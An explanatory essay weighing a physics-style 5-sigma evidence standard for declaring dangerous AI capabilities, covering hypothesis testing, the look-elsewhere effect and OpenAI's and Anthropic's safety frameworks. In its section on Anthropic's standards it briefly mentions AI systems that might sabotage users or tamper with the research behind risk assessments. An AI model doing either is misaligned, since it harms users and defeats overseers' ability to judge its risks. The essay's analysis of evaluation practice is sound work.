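# Should a 5-sigma standard decide when an AI system has crossed a dangerous capability threshold?

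## What would a 5-sigma rule for AI capabilities say?

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Several companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that list the abilities they worry about and the precautions each would require. Test results are seldom clear-cut, so someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the company acts.

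Particle physicists claim a discovery when an observed effect lies at least five standard deviations, or 5 sigma, from the prediction of established theory (Lyons, 2023, *Five sigma revisited*). Chance alone would produce so large a departure about once in 3.5 million tries, roughly the odds of calling 22 coin tosses correctly in a row. Physicists set the bar this high partly because of past false discoveries and hidden measurement errors. A 5-sigma rule for AI would apply the same standard to claims that a system has crossed a dangerous capability threshold.

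Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model helps novices make a biological weapon. Researchers cannot ethically ask people to make one, so they substitute safer tasks that draw on similar skills. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of industry practice, describes a common design for these studies, known as uplift trials, in which biology novices attempt laboratory-related tasks, some with the model's help and others with only ordinary online resources. If each group has 100 people, and 20 succeed without the model and 35 with it, the developer must then declare the dangerous capability present, absent or not determined.

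OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the same three outcomes. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", meaning further evidence such as expert testing or laboratory studies.

### What a declaration is about

Almost any model that can explain biology helps a novice a little, so calling a dangerous capability "present" has to mean more than that the model gives some help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines a capability threshold as a reference level at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools that person already has.

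The definition depends on who that person is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the same model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert and a state weapons programme. OpenAI's lower biological threshold concerns novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. In the imagined trial, the developer sets the threshold at a doubling, so the model crosses it if it raises the novices' success rate from 20 percent to 40 percent or more.

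Declaring a capability "present" triggers commitments that developers have made in advance. At its novice threshold, Anthropic commits to filters that screen for dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass those filters, continual attempts to break the filters, and tighter security. OpenAI requires safeguards before outside release at its "High" level. Its "Critical" level covers such things as novel pathogens and attacks on hardened computer systems, and there its rules require it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Even a suspicion can delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after a security incident and early signs that a coming model might be Critical.

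### Sigma, p-values and the two kinds of error

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data count strongly against it. For a physicist, the null hypothesis is usually that known physics explains everything the detector records. For the developer, the null hypothesis might be that the model gives novices no help.

Even if that is true, two groups of 100 people will rarely achieve exactly the same number of successes. One group will happen to contain more careful or luckier people. Sigma, the standard deviation, measures the usual size of such chance differences. The distance between the trial's result and the null hypothesis, counted in sigmas, is approximately

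$$z=\frac{p_m-p_c-d}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n}+\dfrac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n}}}$$

Here $p_m$ is the success rate with the model, $p_c$ is the rate without it, $n$ is the number of people in each group, and $d$ is the difference that the null hypothesis predicts. With 35 successes in the model group, 20 in the other, and a predicted difference of zero, the numerator is 0.15 and the denominator is about 0.062, so the result is 2.4 sigma from the null hypothesis.

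The p-value converts that distance into the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those seen if the null hypothesis is true. For 2.4 sigma it is about 1 in 125. This figure is one-sided, meaning it counts only extreme results in which the group with the model does better. The table gives the one-sided p-value for three common bars and the number of successes the model's group would need to meet each one if 20 of the 100 people without the model succeeded.

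| Bar | Chance of a result this extreme if the null hypothesis is true | Successes needed with the model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | about 1 in 44 | 33 |
| 3 sigma | about 1 in 741 | 39 |
| 5 sigma | about 1 in 3.5 million | 52 |

A developer raises a false alarm by declaring a dangerous capability that the model lacks, and commits a miss by failing to declare one that it has. When the null hypothesis is "no help", the sigma level limits false alarms. If the model is useless to novices, a 5-sigma bar will produce a false alarm in about one in 3.5 million such trials.

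The bar doesn't limit how often a test misses a real effect. That depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and falls as the bar goes up. A model exactly at the developer's danger line would give about 40 successes in a typical trial, which is enough to pass 3 sigma but well short of the 52 needed for 5 sigma.

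A p-value of 1 in 3.5 million means that data at least this extreme would be that rare if the capability were absent, not that there is a 1 in 3.5 million chance that the capability is absent. Lyons illustrates the difference by noting that perhaps 60 percent of murderers eat toast in the morning, but the chance that a given toast-eater is a murderer is about one in a million.

The probability that a model has a dangerous capability depends on both the test data and how likely the capability was before the test. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have the capability, and a test with a 2-sigma bar catches 8 of them. About 1 in 44 of the 990 harmless models will also pass the bar, producing about 22 or 23 false alarms. Only about a quarter of the models that pass will then have the capability. If 500 of the 1,000 models had the capability and the test caught 400 of them, about 97 percent of the models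 that passed would have it, although the bar and its p-value are the same.

### Which claim has to be disproved

So far the developer has assumed that the model is harmless and looked for evidence against that. It could instead assume that the model is dangerous and require evidence that it isn't. The null hypothesis would then be that the model at least doubles the novices' success rate, which puts $d$ at 0.20 in the formula. The developer would declare the capability absent only if the result fell far enough below that level.

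Suppose that 20 people succeed in each group. This result is at 0 sigma against a null hypothesis of no help, and about 3.5 sigma below what a null hypothesis of a doubling predicts. A developer that required 3 sigma to rule out a doubling could clear the model, but one that required 5 sigma could not. Clearing the model at 5 sigma in a trial of this size would require 13 or fewer successes among its users, so the model would have to hinder them.

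"A 5-sigma rule" can therefore mean two quite different things:

- A 5-sigma bar for declaring a capability **present** takes absence as the null hypothesis. It guards against false alarms, and the burden of proof falls on whoever believes that the model is dangerous.
- A 5-sigma bar for declaring a capability **absent** takes presence as the null hypothesis. It guards against misses, and the burden falls on whoever believes that the model is safe.

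If the developer adopted both bars in the imagined trial, it would declare the capability present at 52 successes or more and absent at 13 or fewer. Any result from 14 to 51 would count as not determined. If the developer carries on without new safeguards after such a result, it is treating the model as harmless until proven dangerous, whatever its framework calls the result. If it applies the safeguards while it gathers more data, it is assuming the model is dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise.

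The two null hypotheses, "no help" and "at least a doubling", can both be false. A very large trial could contradict both by showing, for instance, that the model raises success from 20 to 30 percent. The right declaration would then be "absent", because the model helps but by less than the threshold. Evidence against "no help" is therefore evidence of some uplift, and a developer that wants to prove a dangerous amount has to test against the threshold itself.

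A common error is to confuse the two bars and treat a failure to prove that a capability is present as proof that it is absent. According to CSIS, a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on the completion of a multi-stage biology task. That result did not establish uplift, but whether it ruled out a dangerous amount depends on how much uplift the trial could have detected. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution with negative results because a larger trial might reveal an effect that chance variation had hidden. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends following up a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits that the researchers set in advance.

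The same problem arises in simpler tests, in which testers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1 percent chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a public test with 313 prompts. To rule out a harm rate of 1 percent with a 5 percent risk of error, testers need 299 prompts without a single harmful answer. By the same arithmetic, ruling it out at 5 sigma would take 1,499 prompts without a harmful answer.

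### Whether anyone has set such a bar

No AI developer or government appears to have adopted a 5-sigma rule in either form. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall", meaning that most of their alarms should be right and they should catch most of the real cases, but it sets no figure for either. It does set in advance the automated test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but the Safety Advisory Group then reaches its conclusion by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August.

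The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 sets no sigma level or other significance level. Anthropic says AI is changing too quickly for the company to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

Both companies put numbers in some of their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes doubling the rate of AI progress, and one of OpenAI's criteria is developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. These numbers define how much capability is too much, while a sigma level would define how sure the company must be that a model has reached that amount. The two documents leave the required level of certainty to judgment.

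However, they differ on the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model stays below the preset scores on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. This is close to taking the absence of the capability as the null hypothesis, although OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. In October 2024, by contrast, Anthropic began to require "an affirmative case" that its models were far enough from the thresholds. This takes the presence of the capability as the null hypothesis, but sets no number for how strong the case must be.

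Legislation does not seem to fill the gap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A law that relies on a company's own framework also adopts that framework's standard of proof, if any.

Writing down some standard could help make verdicts more consistent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. Without a shared standard, two evaluators who agree on every score in the imagined trial could still disagree about the verdict, if one accepts 2 sigma and the other requires 5.

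Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers running uplift trials choose the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement in performance, and recruit enough people to detect it with 95 percent power. Their significance level is 0.05, or about 1.6 sigma in a one-sided test, which is a much lower bar for declaring uplift than the 5 sigma physicists use. The power requirement also limits the chance of missing an effect of the chosen size to 5 percent, whereas a sigma threshold for declaring a capability present sets no such limit.

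## Why does particle physics demand 5 sigma, and only for discoveries?

In the 1960s physicists searched for new particles by firing beams into bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks. The particles they wanted usually decayed too soon to leave a track, so physicists used the particles left by the decay to calculate the mass of whatever had produced them. They plotted these masses as a histogram, a bar chart with one bar, or bin, for each small range of mass. A new particle would appear as a bump, where a few neighbouring bins stood higher than the rest, but chance can also produce bumps.

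In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld, a physicist at Berkeley, estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, as Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons recount in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026). About one in 741 of these would reach 3 sigma by chance, so physicists could expect some 135 such bumps a year. At 4 sigma the rate is about one in 32,000, or three a year. At 5 sigma it is one in 3.5 million, or one every 35 years.

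Chance could produce a bump in many places on each histogram. Dorigo (2016), in *Extraordinary Claims*, quotes Rosenfeld's estimate that a typical histogram had 40 bins, so a physicist could find a bump in 40 places if it was one bin wide, in 39 if it was two bins wide, and so on. Physicists who saw something promising would then discard some of the events to try to make it clearer. Rosenfeld thought this could easily turn a bump of 2 or 3 sigma into one of 4 or 5, writing that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm". He advised theorists to wait for effects of nearly 5 sigma, and experimenters to repeat the experiment if the effect was smaller.

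His colleague Gerry Lynch made the same point with a computer program called GAME. When a physicist brought him an exciting bump, Lynch drew a smooth curve through the data, generated a hundred imitation histograms from the curve, and hid the real one among them. The first physicist to play picked two of the imitations as significant, but not his own histogram.

Dorigo repeated the game in 2016 with sets of 100 histograms, each containing 1,000 random entries in 40 bins. In one set, the most striking bump was a pair of neighbouring bins with 80 entries instead of the expected 50, a 3.9-sigma excess. A pair chosen in advance would show an excess that large about once in 18,000 tries. But 100 histograms contain 3,900 neighbouring pairs, so roughly one set in five will have such a bump somewhere.

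Rosenfeld's advice took a generation to become a rule. When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced the W boson in 1983, it relied on six events and no statistical analysis. The top quark was the turning point. In 1994 the CDF experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, had a 2.8-sigma excess and claimed only "evidence". A year later CDF had reached 5.0 sigma and its rival D0 4.6, and both claimed an "observation" (Staley 2016, *Pragmatic warrant for frequentist statistical practice*). Physicists now conventionally claim evidence at 3 sigma and discovery at 5.

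### Counting the places where chance could strike

Physicists call Rosenfeld's problem the look-elsewhere effect. The more places they search, the more likely they are to find a striking signal in one of them by chance. Lyons illustrates it with an archaeologist who noticed that a line through two of the stones at Stonehenge pointed at an ancient monument in France. The probability of that particular alignment was tiny, but the probability that some pair of stones would point at some ancient monument, somewhere in the world, is above 50 percent.

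To allow for the effect, physicists calculate two p-values. The local p-value is the probability that chance would produce so large an excess at the one mass where it appeared. The global p-value is the probability that chance would do so anywhere in the range they searched. If that range amounts to $k$ independent places, then

$$p_{\text{global}}=1-(1-p_{\text{local}})^k\approx k\,p_{\text{local}}$$

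where the approximation holds as long as the answer is small.

The Higgs boson shows how much this can matter. ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, announced the particle in July 2012. Its mass wasn't known in advance, so ATLAS searched from 110 to 600 GeV. It found its largest excess of events at about 126 GeV, where the local significance was 5.9 sigma, or a p-value of 1.7 in a billion. Allowing for the whole search range made the p-value about 100 times larger, which gave a global significance of 5.1 sigma.

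The significance depends on the range searched. Cowan (2013) notes in *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* that the ATLAS figure is 5.3 sigma if the range stops at 150 GeV. CMS had 5.0 sigma locally and, as Staley reports, 4.5 sigma over a range from 110 to 145 GeV. There is no obviously correct range, because the excess could have appeared in a different analysis or experiment. A graduate student might count only the places in her own histogram where an excess could have appeared, while CERN's director-general might count every analysis of CERN's data.

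This is why most physicists still apply the 5-sigma bar to the local figure, even though they can now calculate a global one for any single search. The gap between, say, 3 and 5 sigma allows for all the searches that nobody counts. A team that checks its results repeatedly as data come in is also more likely to cross the bar by chance. Grosso and colleagues judge this effect modest at 5 sigma, and note that e-values, a newer measure of evidence, stay valid however often a team looks.

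### Errors, long shots and embarrassment

Chance isn't the only thing the margin has to absorb. A systematic error is a bias in the measurement, such as a detector that reads slightly high, and collecting more data doesn't remove it. Physicists estimate how large such errors might be and include them in their sigma. If $\Delta$ is the size of the apparent effect, its significance is roughly

$$Z=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{stat}}^2+\sigma_{\text{syst}}^2}}$$

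where $\sigma_{\text{stat}}$ is the usual size of chance variation and $\sigma_{\text{syst}}$ is the estimated size of the systematic errors.

Estimating systematic errors often involves guesswork. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*, considers a result in which these errors dominate and are twice as large as the physicists thought. A 5-sigma effect then becomes a 2.5-sigma effect, and its p-value rises about 20,000-fold, to one in 160. A 3-sigma effect would fall to 1.5 sigma, which is very weak evidence for a discovery. If chance and systematic errors contribute equally to begin with, the same mistake reduces 5 sigma to 3.2.

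Experience also taught physicists to be wary. In 2015 both ATLAS and CMS recorded more pairs of photons with a combined energy of 750 GeV than expected, but the excess did not appear in the larger samples they collected in 2016. There had been many such 3- and 4-sigma effects before. Joe Incandela, who led CMS at the time of the Higgs announcement, gave Staley a related reason, quoted in *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics*. New data or a change in the analysis can easily lower a result by one sigma. A result that drops from 5 to 4 is still solid, but one that drops from 4 to 3 is marginal. The historical argument is weaker than it sounds, however. Lyons suggested in 2013 that someone should check whether 5-sigma claims have turned out false less often than 4-sigma claims.

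Another reason to demand 5 sigma is that most proposed new particles were unlikely to exist in the first place. The odds that an effect is real, given the data, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are if the effect is real than if it isn't. By a formula in Cousins's *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2014), this ratio is at most about 90 for a 3-sigma result and about 270,000 for a 5-sigma result. If the prior odds of a new particle are 1 to 1,000, it has at best about one chance in 12 of being real after a 3-sigma result, but the odds in its favour could be as high as 270 to 1 after a 5-sigma result. A 3-sigma result might be enough for a claim that started with even odds.

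The remaining reason is the damage a false discovery would do. When physicists announce a new particle, theorists try to explain it and experimenters redirect their work towards it. Even an unconfirmed oddity can take up years of work. In 1995 CDF recorded a single collision that no known process seemed to explain, and according to Dorigo it set off a ten-year hunt for others like it, along with dozens of theoretical papers. Nobody found another. Junk and Lyons (2021), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, add that a public retraction would embarrass all of the 3,000 or more people who sign a typical ATLAS or CMS paper. They also point out that competing teams need to share a threshold, because otherwise credit for discoveries would go to whoever had the lowest standards.

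### Results that cleared the bar and were still in doubt

In 2011 the OPERA experiment timed neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, on their way from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. They seemed to arrive sooner than light would have, with a significance of 6 sigma. Most physicists suspected a mistake, because faster-than-light travel would have overturned relativity. After checks by a neighbouring experiment and special runs of the beam, it turned out that a loose cable had caused the error and the neutrinos had not travelled faster than light.

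A higher bar would not reliably have caught the error. A fault like this one shifts every measurement in the same direction, so timing more neutrinos would have reduced the chance variation but not the shift. Staley mentions an erroneous result of 20 sigma.

The W boson's mass has proved harder to settle. In 2022 CDF published a value based on data from a collider that had shut down years earlier. It differed by 7 sigma from the prediction of the Standard Model, the established theory of particles and forces. A later ATLAS measurement disagreed with CDF's. When Lyons wrote about the conflict in July 2023, physicists were waiting for a measurement from CMS. CMS announced its value in September 2024, and it agreed with the Standard Model and not with CDF. Physicists have not accepted the 7-sigma discrepancy as a discovery, although it exceeds the usual 5-sigma threshold.

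Junk and Lyons say that in such cases, chance is no longer a plausible explanation at 5 sigma, and the argument turns to systematic errors. Cowan doubts that physicists need 5 sigma even to rule out chance. He thinks people stop asking whether a signal is a fluctuation at closer to 3 sigma, provided they have made a reasonable allowance for the look-elsewhere effect. The question then is whether they have found new physics or an error they don't understand, and p-values weren't designed to answer that.

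### Why an exclusion needs only 95 percent

Most searches find nothing new, and physicists then work out which proposed particles they can rule out. Ruling out a particle takes only 95 percent confidence, or about 1.6 sigma, far below the 5 sigma required for a discovery. This means that if the particle existed, data showing so little sign of it would turn up less than 5 percent of the time.

Physicists accept a much higher error rate when ruling out a particle than when claiming a discovery. If no new particle exists at a given mass, a 5-sigma standard produces a false discovery there about once in 3.5 million tries. The 95 percent standard for exclusion may wrongly rule out a real particle once in 20 tries, a rate about 174,000 times as high.

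Physicists accept a weaker standard for exclusions mainly because a wrong exclusion can be corrected. Grosso and colleagues call it "an error of omission". Another team will find the particle later, or the same team will find it with more data, and meanwhile nobody has reorganised a research programme around a mistake. Physicists also treat exclusions as provisional in practice. Before the Higgs discovery, experiments at LEP, an earlier CERN collider, had excluded a Higgs boson lighter than 114.4 GeV at 95 percent confidence. Grosso and colleagues argue that later searches should still have included that region among the places the particle might appear, because most physicists would have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there.

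Physicists can tolerate the low bar for two other reasons. The look-elsewhere effect doesn't arise, because they test each possible mass separately and a particle's absence at one mass isn't evidence about the others. And most proposed particles don't exist, as Junk and Lyons point out, so there are few real ones to exclude by mistake. If one proposed particle in 100 is real and physicists wrongly exclude 5 percent of the real ones, they will make that mistake for only one proposal in 2,000.

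They do guard against one kind of unearned exclusion. An experiment may be too weak to detect a particle and still, through an unlucky dip in the data, appear to rule it out. So many physicists use a quantity called $CL_s$:

$$CL_s=\frac{P(\text{a result this low, if the particle exists})}{P(\text{a result this low, if it does not})}$$

They exclude the particle only if this ratio is below 0.05. Suppose a result this low would occur 4 percent of the time with the particle and 5 percent of the time without it. The ordinary test would exclude the particle, because 4 percent is below the test's 5 percent threshold. But the experiment could hardly tell the two cases apart, so $CL_s$ is 4/5, or 0.8, and they do not exclude the particle.

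Anyone who borrows the 5-sigma rule for AI has to decide what to do with this other half of the convention. In the trial imagined earlier, a developer that copied the physicists exactly would declare the capability present at 52 or more successes with the model's help, and absent at 29 or fewer. The developer would clear about one in 20 models that doubled the success rate.

Physicists can wait for more data because an undiscovered particle does no harm in the meantime. But if an AI developer misses a dangerous capability, many people may be using the model by the time a larger trial finishes. Later data can correct the developer's verdict but can't undo what someone has already done with the model. Physicists can also expect most proposed particles not to exist, whereas a developer building ever more capable models can't assume that a given capability will stay absent. The reasons for a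 95 percent bar on exclusions therefore don't apply to AI. A developer that adopts only the 5-sigma bar for discoveries is using a standard that physicists designed for situations where missing something does little harm.

### When does so extreme a bar make sense?

Six days after the Higgs announcement, the statistician Tony O'Hagan wrote to fellow Bayesians, who use probability to express how strongly one should believe a hypothesis. *Is Particle Physics Bad Science?* (Error Statistics Philosophy, 2012) reprints his letter, which asked, on behalf of the prominent Bayesian Dennis Lindley, why physicists had demanded such extreme evidence. O'Hagan wrote that the demand makes sense to a Bayesian only if the particle was extremely improbable beforehand, or if the consequences of a false announcement would be "dire in the extreme". He thought neither was true of the Higgs.

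He had a point about the prior odds. Cowan says that most particle physicists would have bet on the Higgs boson well before there was direct evidence for it. ATLAS and CMS already had excesses of 2.9 and 3.1 sigma, at about the same mass, in their 2011 data. If the only aim had been to reach a reasonable belief, they could have stopped sooner.

Staley, a philosopher of science, defends the physicists on practical grounds. He argues that announcing a discovery has consequences that a private belief doesn't. Other physicists start to use the particle as a premise in their own work, and anyone who doubts it has to explain why. The Large Hadron Collider was also enormously expensive and had become a public showcase for science, so a retraction could have damaged the field's funding and fed distrust of scientists generally. ATLAS and CMS needed to persuade people who didn't share their confidence.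 To do that, they had to rule out chance beyond serious dispute and also show that the signal appeared in several kinds of decay, at matching masses and at about the rates that theory predicted.

Staley also explains why physicists don't insist on 8 sigma. A bar that is too high makes them likely to miss a real particle, and a correct discovery is valuable because it opens up research that would otherwise have to wait. He accepts that weighing these consequences doesn't single out 5 sigma. His defence at least partly answers O'Hagan's second condition by showing that a false announcement would have done more harm than O'Hagan allowed. But he defends a high bar specifically for the Higgs search, and his argument carries over to another field only if the consequences of error are similar there.

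### A different bar for each search

If the right bar depends on how plausible the effect is, the consequences of a mistake, systematic errors and the number of places searched, it should vary from one search to another. Lyons drew that conclusion in 2013 and suggested a bar for each of 14 searches, to apply after a rough correction for the look-elsewhere effect. He meant the numbers to provoke discussion, not to serve as strict rules. Seven of the 14 appear here.

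| Search | Would it be a surprise? | Impact | Look-elsewhere effect | Systematic errors a concern? | Suggested sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No | Low | None | No | 3 |
| Anomaly in the muon's magnetism | Yes | High | None | Yes | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | Unknown mass | Medium | 5 |
| A fourth family of particles | Yes | High | Unknown mass and decay | No | 6 |
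| Supersymmetry (a partner for every known particle) | Yes | Very high | Very large | Yes | 7 |
| Gravitational waves | No | High | Enormous | Yes | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | None | Yes | More than 8 |

Single top quarks are at the bottom because the Standard Model predicted them, so finding them was no surprise. Physicists had also already measured the top quark's mass, so they knew where to look. Gravitational waves were expected too, but they can arrive at any time and in many different forms, so there are a vast number of ways for random noise to resemble a signal. Lyons considers it illogical to penalise an experiment that measures one quantity because other experiments search in thousands of places.

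The grades still require judgment, since Lyons gives no formula that turns "very high" impact and "medium" surprise into a 5, and another physicist could fill in the last column differently. Requiring more than 8 sigma for faster-than-light neutrinos also seems odd, given that OPERA's error came from a cable rather than a statistical fluctuation. Lyons says it would be far better to deal with uncertain systematic errors directly than to raise the bar for everyone. He passes on a suggestion for doing so from Robert Cousins, a member of CMS. A team whose result exceeds 5 sigma should work out how much larger its systematic errors would have to be to bring the result down to 5, and then ask whether errors of that size are believable.

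Cousins goes further and writes of "the mythology of 5σ". He considers Rosenfeld's rule sensible for its original problem, which was searching thousands of histograms without knowing where a particle might appear. But many physicists no longer know where the number came from. Some apply it to results already corrected for the look-elsewhere effect, and some to measurements of a single quantity, where that effect doesn't arise. He believes experienced physicists informally weigh the size of the effect, their prior belief and the consequences of being wrong, whatever the official threshold, rather than reacting automatically to a p-value. Incandela likewise told Staley that CMS neither regards 5 sigma as absolutely necessary nor assumes that every 5-sigma result is correct.

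That flexibility depends on a community of specialists who can see each other's methods and argue about them for years. If 5 sigma were made a rule for people without that background, they would be applying the number without the judgment physicists use alongside it.

### How 5 sigma can favour the null hypothesis

There is also a mathematical objection to any fixed sigma threshold, known as the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. The same number of sigmas can be strong evidence against the null hypothesis in a small experiment and strong evidence for it in a large one. The statistician Harold Jeffreys described the paradox in the 1930s, and Lindley made it famous in 1957.

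Lyons gives a simple example. Physicists count events of a certain kind. They expect 1 event if only known processes are at work, and 10 if a particular new particle exists. They see 10. Known processes would produce that many or more about once in 9 million tries, so the result is at 5.2 sigma. The count also matches what physicists expect if the particle exists, and the likelihood ratio is more than a million to one in its favour.

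If the experiment runs ten times as long, the two predictions become 10 events and 100. Suppose the physicists now see 31. Known processes alone would very rarely produce so many, and the result is 5.3 sigma, slightly more significant than before. But 31 is further from 100 than from 10, and the likelihood ratio now favours known processes by about 120 million to one. A physicist who looked only at the sigma would announce the particle in both cases.

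Most likely neither hypothesis will turn out to be right, and the detector has a fault or there is some other explanation. So Junk and Lyons say that physicists who want to claim a specific discovery must also check that the data fit that discovery.

In the full version of the paradox the new effect could have any size within some range. Cousins shows that the likelihood ratio in favour of the null hypothesis is then approximately

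$$\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{no effect})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{some effect})}\approx\frac{\tau}{\sigma_{\text{tot}}}\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

Here $z$ is the number of sigmas, $\tau$ is the range of effect sizes that seemed plausible beforehand, and $\sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the uncertainty of the measurement. For a 3-sigma result, the exponential term is about 0.011. If the plausible range is 10 times the uncertainty, the data favour a real effect by about 9 to 1. With 10,000 times as much data, the uncertainty is 100 times smaller, and a 3-sigma result favours no effect by about 11 to 1. At 5 sigma, the plausible range would have to be about 270,000 times the uncertainty before the data began to favour no effect. The 5-sigma standard therefore gives a good deal of protection against this reversal, but how strongly a 5-sigma result supports a real effect still depends on the size of the experiment.

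The required significance should therefore rise as data accumulate, but Lyons sees no obvious way to arrange this, and physicists keep it at 5 sigma. There is also no agreed Bayesian replacement, because the answer depends on $\tau$, and people can reasonably disagree about which effects were plausible beforehand.

O'Hagan's letter raised a related worry that, with enough data, a test can nearly always reject a null hypothesis, because in most subjects no effect is ever exactly zero. Cousins replies that fundamental physics is unusual. Physicists have serious reasons to think that the Standard Model may be right to far more decimal places than they can measure, and any real departure from it, however small, could point to a new force. The 5-sigma rule suits a science in which there may be no effect at all and an effect of any size would be important. A capability threshold, by contrast, depends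 on how much a model helps.

### Three bars in place of one

In November 2026 Grosso and colleagues proposed a new set of conventions, one of which is stricter than current practice. A claim of physics beyond the Standard Model would still need 5 sigma, but in global significance, so each team would have to correct openly for the places it searched. ATLAS's Higgs result would have met this standard, but CMS's, at 4.5 sigma, would not have, at least on its own.

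They would ask for 3.5 sigma to confirm something the Standard Model already predicts, such as the production of Higgs bosons in pairs. For broad searches that look for anything unusual, including those that use machine learning, they would set the bar at 3 sigma, again after correction. The team would report a result above that bar as an anomaly, not a discovery, so that someone could test it on fresh data with a definite hypothesis and the full 5-sigma standard.

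A simulation in the same paper shows how a strict standard can miss real signals at the screening stage. It used 50 data sets, 10 of which contained a real signal, and was repeated 3,000 times. A correction that kept the chance of even one false lead to about 4 percent found an average of 3.4 of the 10 signals. A looser method, which kept the share of false leads among the flagged sets to about 4 percent, found an average of 4.9. The paper recommends the looser method for screening because a false lead at that stage wastes only the effort of a follow-up study.

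## How have AI developers decided that a threshold was crossed?

At an AI company, a few people decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and they often keep part of the evidence secret, whereas in particle physics hundreds of specialists may argue over a result before the field accepts it. Anthropic has made such decisions about help with biological and chemical weapons and about the automation of AI research, and in both cases it acted before its tests had settled the question.

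### Who decides, and how sure they must be

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Every three to six months, the company's specialists draft a Risk Report on its models, and other staff and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The two executives then decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on any development or release plans that depend on it. They must report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Those two bodies have to approve the report only if Anthropic is defending its plans largely on the ground that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. OpenAI also has insiders judge the evidence, through its Safety Advisory Group.

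Anthropic describes its standard of proof in words, and the standard gets stricter as the danger grows. For AI systems that could help with known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For AI systems that might sabotage their users, the developer's case can be "relatively simple" while the risk is "merely plausible", but it needs more kinds of evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Once AI can automate AI research, analyses of threats from the AI itself should meet "very high evidentiary standards". By then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to tamper with it.

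This resembles Lyons's proposal that physicists should use a different bar for each search, except that Anthropic gives no numbers. Its standards also apply to arguments that the risk is under control, and it doesn't say how strong the evidence that a capability exists must be. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties judge such arguments, and it urges governments to harmonise their "standards of evidence" so that developers don't race to the bottom.

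### Claude Opus 4 and the missing verdict

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 explicitly covered unclear evidence. The company sorted its precautions into AI Safety Levels, and until then had released every Claude model under level 2. Level 2 meant training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defending them against opportunistic theft. Level 3 meant defences that could withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic required level 3 for models that had reached a capability threshold, and also for models it had "not yet determined" to be "sufficiently far below" one.

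Anthropic relied on the second condition for Claude Opus 4. It released the model under level 3 and wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed those protections. It had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that the next one might, so it had time to prepare. Anthropic concluded from its evidence, which included an uplift trial, that Opus 4 did not need anything stronger than level 3, but it could not rule out a need for level 3 itself.

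A 5-sigma bar for declaring the capability present would not have changed that verdict, since Anthropic didn't declare it present. The choice of safeguards depended on the rule for an undetermined result. If the policy had required level 3 only after someone proved the danger, Anthropic could have released the same model, on the same evidence, with the weaker safeguards.

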